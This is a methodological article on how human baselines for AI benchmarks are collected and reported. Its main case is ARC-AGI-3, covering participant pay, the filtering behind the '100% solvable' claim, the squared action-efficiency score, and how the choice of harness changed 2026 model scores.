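Fernandez and colleagues had the original data, so they could use only the participants whose conditions matched. For a test of spotting fraudulent emails, they used the 99 of 296 people who had received the same feedback and the same share of fraudulent messages. For a memory test with lists of 16 word pairs, they used 29 of 116. The smaller groups make the averages less precise, but an average over everyone would have included people who took a different test.

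Without the original data, the conversion is less reliable. In the study behind CogArena's picture-memory task, people saw two pictures at a time and chose the one they had seen before. In the new version, an agent sees one picture and says whether it is old or new. Fernandez and colleagues converted the scores with a standard model of memory that assumes people favour neither answer. Under this model, someone who chooses correctly 92.5% of the time in the original task would, in the new one, recognise about 85% of old pictures and wrongly call about 15% of new pictures old.

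CogArena also replaced the original study's photographs of objects with simple shapes in varying colours and patterns, which are probably easier to tell apart. If so, people would score higher on the new version than the borrowed score suggests, and using that score would make agents look better relative to people than they are.

The scoring method can magnify such an error. An agent gets 0.5 for matching the average person and more for exceeding it, by an amount that depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose people in the original study averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent that scores 90% on an easier new version gets 0.84. If people would also average 90% on that version, the agent has only matched them and should get 0.5.

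Fernandez and colleagues therefore make no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena, and plan to test people on it next. Until then, the borrowed values are reasonable for putting ten different tasks on one scale, but not for measuring the gap between people and models.

### The same baseline reported twice

The living-room benchmark from the beginning shows how much a report can leave out. Many papers would describe its human baseline like this:

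> Humans achieve 92% on our benchmark, while the best model reaches only 61%, which leaves a large gap.

With some further invented details, a complete report could read:

> Twenty adults each answered all 100 questions and averaged 92.0% (95% interval 90% to 94%, standard deviation between people 4 points, chance level 25%). We recruited them through Prolific in March 2026 from fluent English speakers in the UK, and none had worked on the benchmark. We paid them £12 for a session of about an hour, plus £3 if they scored at least 85%. They began with five practice questions. They saw each question before the video, which played at 1280 by 720 pixels and could be replayed without limit. We asked them not to use AI but did not record their screens. We excluded two more people who failed our attention checks, under a rule we had set in advance. Including them would lower the average to 86.3%.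 At least two people answered each question correctly. Model X (March 2026 version, default reasoning setting, one run, no tools) received the same questions and options with 64 frames of the video. It scored 61%, which is 31 points below the human average (95% interval 22 to 40). These results cover online workers and questions about one room. Every individual answer is in the data file.

A team that later adds a fifth answer option or gives its model a tool for enlarging the video could tell from the second version that it needs new human scores. If it had only the first version, it would probably reuse the old human score of 92%.

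## The steps applied to one benchmark: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Players have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, which get harder.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that people could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, the best model scored 100%. The size of the gap at each point depends on which players, games, scoring rule and harness the foundation chose.

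### Who played, and under what conditions

The foundation needed human results to show that untrained people can solve every game, and to provide a number of actions to measure models against. It therefore tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, on games they were seeing for the first time. Testing in person also made it hard for anyone to use an AI model unnoticed.

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports 486 participants, but a post that ARC Prize published six days earlier reports 458. Neither explains the difference. Sessions took place several times a week, so the post's figure may come from an earlier count, or it may leave out people whose sessions the foundation excluded.

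The participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, or about seven per game, although the paper says that ten people tested each one. The number is probably lower because a session counted only after 30 actions, which left out people who gave up almost at once. This rule probably makes people look slightly more successful, whereas the five-second rule on ARC-AGI-2 had the opposite effect.

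Participants received a fixed $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. A few skipped through the games, leaving hard ones for easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions and suggested that they had misunderstood the incentives. But the bonus rewarded skipping hard games, as it had on ARC-AGI-2, so these participants may have understood the incentives well. The paper doesn't give the number of excluded sessions or the rule for excluding them, so readers can't tell how much the exclusions raised the human results.

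People and models received the same short prompt and the same list of actions, and nobody told either group that this was an ARC test. Participants had one attempt per game but could restart a level. Staff asked them to finish after 20 minutes, and the game ended after 30. Few failures came from the time limit, and many of the people who failed had stopped trying. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for the median successful attempt.

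### "100% solvable" and 42% solved

A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people finished all its levels. If fewer did, the developers watched replays to see where players got stuck and revised the game. They also required that random key presses solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the opening levels, so two successes are good evidence that people can solve a game. But a rule requiring two successes among ten players also admits most games that only one person in five can finish, as the arithmetic for such filters showed.

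ARC Prize has published the human results for the 25 public games, which anyone can play. The table shows the results for four of these games and the total.

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

People finished 42% of the games they attempted. This figure gives more weight to games with more attempts, such as lp85, which had 54. Giving every game equal weight raises it to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

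Most players who failed still got through several levels. According to the paper, players completed 1,614 levels on the public games, a little under two-thirds of the roughly 2,540 they could have completed.

As on ARC-AGI-2, the human score of 100% results from the filter and is not a typical player's score, though someone who reads "humans 100%, AI below 1%" could easily mistake it for one.

The 42% may not hold for the private games, which ARC Prize uses to score models. The paper describes these games as significantly harder than the public ones for both people and AI. But ARC Prize's current testing policy says the opposite about the 55 semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models. Human results for the semi-private games would settle the question, but ARC Prize has released human results only for the public games.

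### From actions to a score

ARC Prize scores models by relative human action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needed. An action is a move in the game. Reasoning and tool calls do not count. For each completed level,

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human baseline ÷ model's actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100%. A model that takes 20 actions scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. An uncompleted level scores 0.

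The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels and a model completes four of them:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

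The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 5.5 ÷ 15, or 37%, even though it completed 80% of the levels. Perfect play on the first four levels could not have raised this above 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

In official runs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human baseline on a level, so it can't attempt later levels. A model that needed 100 actions where people needed 10 would be stopped at 50 and score 0. The 1% example shows how the formula works, but it couldn't occur in an official run.

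The sources differ on whether the limit of 1.15 applies before or after the ratio is squared. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, which would allow a level score of up to 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for these games, follows the official scoring program and applies the limit after squaring. So does *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026). The formula above is therefore very probably the one in use.

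The difference matters when a model makes up for a slow level with fast ones. Suppose a model uses far fewer actions than people on the first four of five levels. Under the documented rule, it can use up to 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game, compared with up to 68% more under the paper's equation.

### From the second-best player to the median

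At launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the first-time players. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15.

One reason was luck. On at least one level, players had to choose early without knowing which option was better, and a wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to reach. A baseline close to the best possible play therefore penalised bad luck instead of poor reasoning. The other reason was that good levels could not make up for a bad one, so a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

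Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 40, 44 and 70 actions. The old baseline is 24 and the new one is 40. A model that takes 48 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 69% under the new one. ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a point. The small effect on models is unsurprising, since they completed very few levels at the time.

The "median player" is the median among people who completed the level, not among all participants. When an even number completed it, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. Only two of 14 players finished the last level of bp35, so the slower of those two sets the baseline, even though the median participant never finished the game.

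When only two or three people completed a level, the second-best player is also the median player. In five of the 25 public games, at most three people finished the game, so the new rule selects the same player as the old one on the last level.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of several games on a single day. Sarafian and colleagues count 15 changed games, more than half of the public set, and warn that comparing scores from before and after that date mixes changes in the agent, the games and the scoring. A paper that cites an ARC-AGI-3 score should therefore give the date of the score, the harness and the set of games.

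### What two settings did to a model's score

In March, ARC Prize tested four leading models on the semi-private games. Using its standard harness, it gave them no tools and told them little more than that they were playing a game and should try to win. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Newer models did no better at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and looked for the causes in 160 replays of their games.

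Earlier scores had suggested that the harness mattered. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% in the standard harness and 97.1% in one built at Duke University, which let the model run code to search its own history of moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% in both harnesses. ARC Prize concluded that the models could read the game screen well enough, but that a harness built around known games may not help on new ones.

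In July, OpenAI found a much simpler cause for part of the gap. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, although it could finish commercial video games in other harnesses. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

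OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's published replays that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale. The two settings reduced the model's deficit against that average on the public games from about 35 points to 10, so more than two-thirds of the apparent gap came from the harness. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but both scores come from the same model and games, and the settings contain no advice about how to play.

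Specialised harnesses raised scores further. Sarafian and colleagues combined Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in a six-role system that wrote and tested a program describing each game. The system scored 38.4% on the public games, although each model had scored about 0.5% on the semi-private ones in the standard harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 98.98% with two newer Claude models. They used the stronger model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the higher result, an advantage no human participant had.

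High scores on the public games are weak evidence of skill at unfamiliar games, because anyone who builds a harness can study the public ones first. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### GPT-6 Astra and the November results

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard one let the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

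| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness. The low setting did worse than no reasoning, which may be chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run.

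At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%. The overall score can't show such a lead because level scores are capped at 1.15 and game scores at 100%. Without the level cap, a model that used half as many actions as the human baseline would score 4 on that level.

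News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

Other companies' models soon reached similar scores. The table is from ARC Prize's *Results*, whose latest entry is from 20 November.

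| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The page lists one score per model without naming the harness, even though ARC Prize promised in September to label each result. The GPT-6 score matches the Provider Adapter run. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the provider's adapter to score 100%. The benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but it still separates them from smaller ones, some of which score below 3%.

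The foundation also runs a competition on the fully private games, in which entries have no internet access and limited hardware. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the 2026 round, announced on 4 December, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model, one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. The entry's agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and record the results in files.

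These entries show that a cheap system built for ARC-AGI-3 can do well on games it has not seen. They are weaker evidence on whether a general-purpose model can approach a new kind of task without such preparation, which the official tests are meant to measure.

### The critics and ARC Prize's replies

Critics objected to the scoring as soon as the benchmark came out. momom2, a LessWrong commenter, called the contrast between "100%" and "below 1%" "basically p-hacking", a term for choosing an analysis to get a desired result. Their main complaints were that the formula squares the penalty for extra actions, that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and that official tests exclude better harnesses.

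ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers the unsquared version too generous to brute-force search. Without squaring, a model that takes twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. Squaring is defensible, but it makes middling scores hard to interpret. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and many readers would take that to mean it failed most of the games.

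The squaring explains very little of the first gap, however. Because of the cut-off at five times the baseline, any completed level scores at least (1 ÷ 5)², or 4%. A model with a total of 0.5% must have failed levels carrying at least 87% of the weight. Without squaring, it would have scored at most about 2.5%.

The complaint about the baseline is stronger, and replacing the second-best player with the median addressed only part of it. People who fail a level still have no effect on its baseline, and a score of 100% still does not represent the average participant. momom2 estimated the average human score at 40 to 80%, a range that includes OpenAI's 48%. Using 48% as the reference would have halved the gap in March, but a model at 0.5% would still have been far behind.

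This choice of baseline also makes the later model results more impressive. Astra used fewer actions than the median of the people who completed each level, and those people probably play better than the average participant.

ARC Prize argued that a general intelligence should not need a harness designed for a particular task. It gave the example of Opus 4.6, which a special harness helped on one game but not on another. The example is good evidence against giving credit for task-specific help, but it does not apply to OpenAI's two settings, which are the same for every task.

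The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July, arguing that a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. In September, the foundation decided to report results from both harnesses, because the standard one compares models under the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it.

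The Provider Adapter is the better harness for comparing models with people. A participant who discovers that a key rotates a block still remembers this on the next move, along with the reasons for trying the key. Under the standard harness, a model loses most of that information unless it writes it down. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, in which it wrote its own maze solvers and other programs. This gave Astra more than the participants had, since they worked without a code interpreter or a scratch pad.

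### Reading the first gap and its closing

The March scores were good evidence that leading models could not learn an unfamiliar game in a bare harness, but they were a poor guide to what the same models could do with a working memory. Better memory did not close the gap immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 10 points below the average participant with both of OpenAI's settings. The rest of the change came from newer models. Astra scored 62.7% in the same kind of harness in which its predecessor had scored 7.8%.

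Training on similar games may explain some of that improvement. ARC Prize believes this happened on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. By April, people had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The private games mostly use different mechanics, so such training helps less there, but it could still help.

Whatever its cause, Astra's result supports the claim that a general-purpose model can now work out the rules of these games and finish them with fewer actions than most of the people who succeed. The benchmark's designers had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even after models began to solve the games. But ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

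The size of Astra's lead is less certain, because participants had little reason to save actions. They earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished, however many actions they took, and had 90 minutes to play as many games as they could. Pressing a few extra keys to see what happens takes almost no time. If the bonus had depended on the number of actions, people would probably have used fewer, and Astra's 51.7% advantage would have been smaller.

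The score also doesn't measure the time and money that go into each action. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A model can reason between moves for as long as its budget allows, while a participant had to keep playing to finish within 20 minutes.

People and models also seem to learn the games differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and found that they drew on prior knowledge and described the games in qualitative terms. Astra kept notes in its own compact algebra, with coordinates, object lengths and numbered steps. Its success is still real, but this approach might work less well in a game where objects are hard to reduce to coordinates.

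ARC Prize said at launch that a top score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it does not regard the result as proof. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can test a guess once and rely on the answer, which people can rarely do outside a game.
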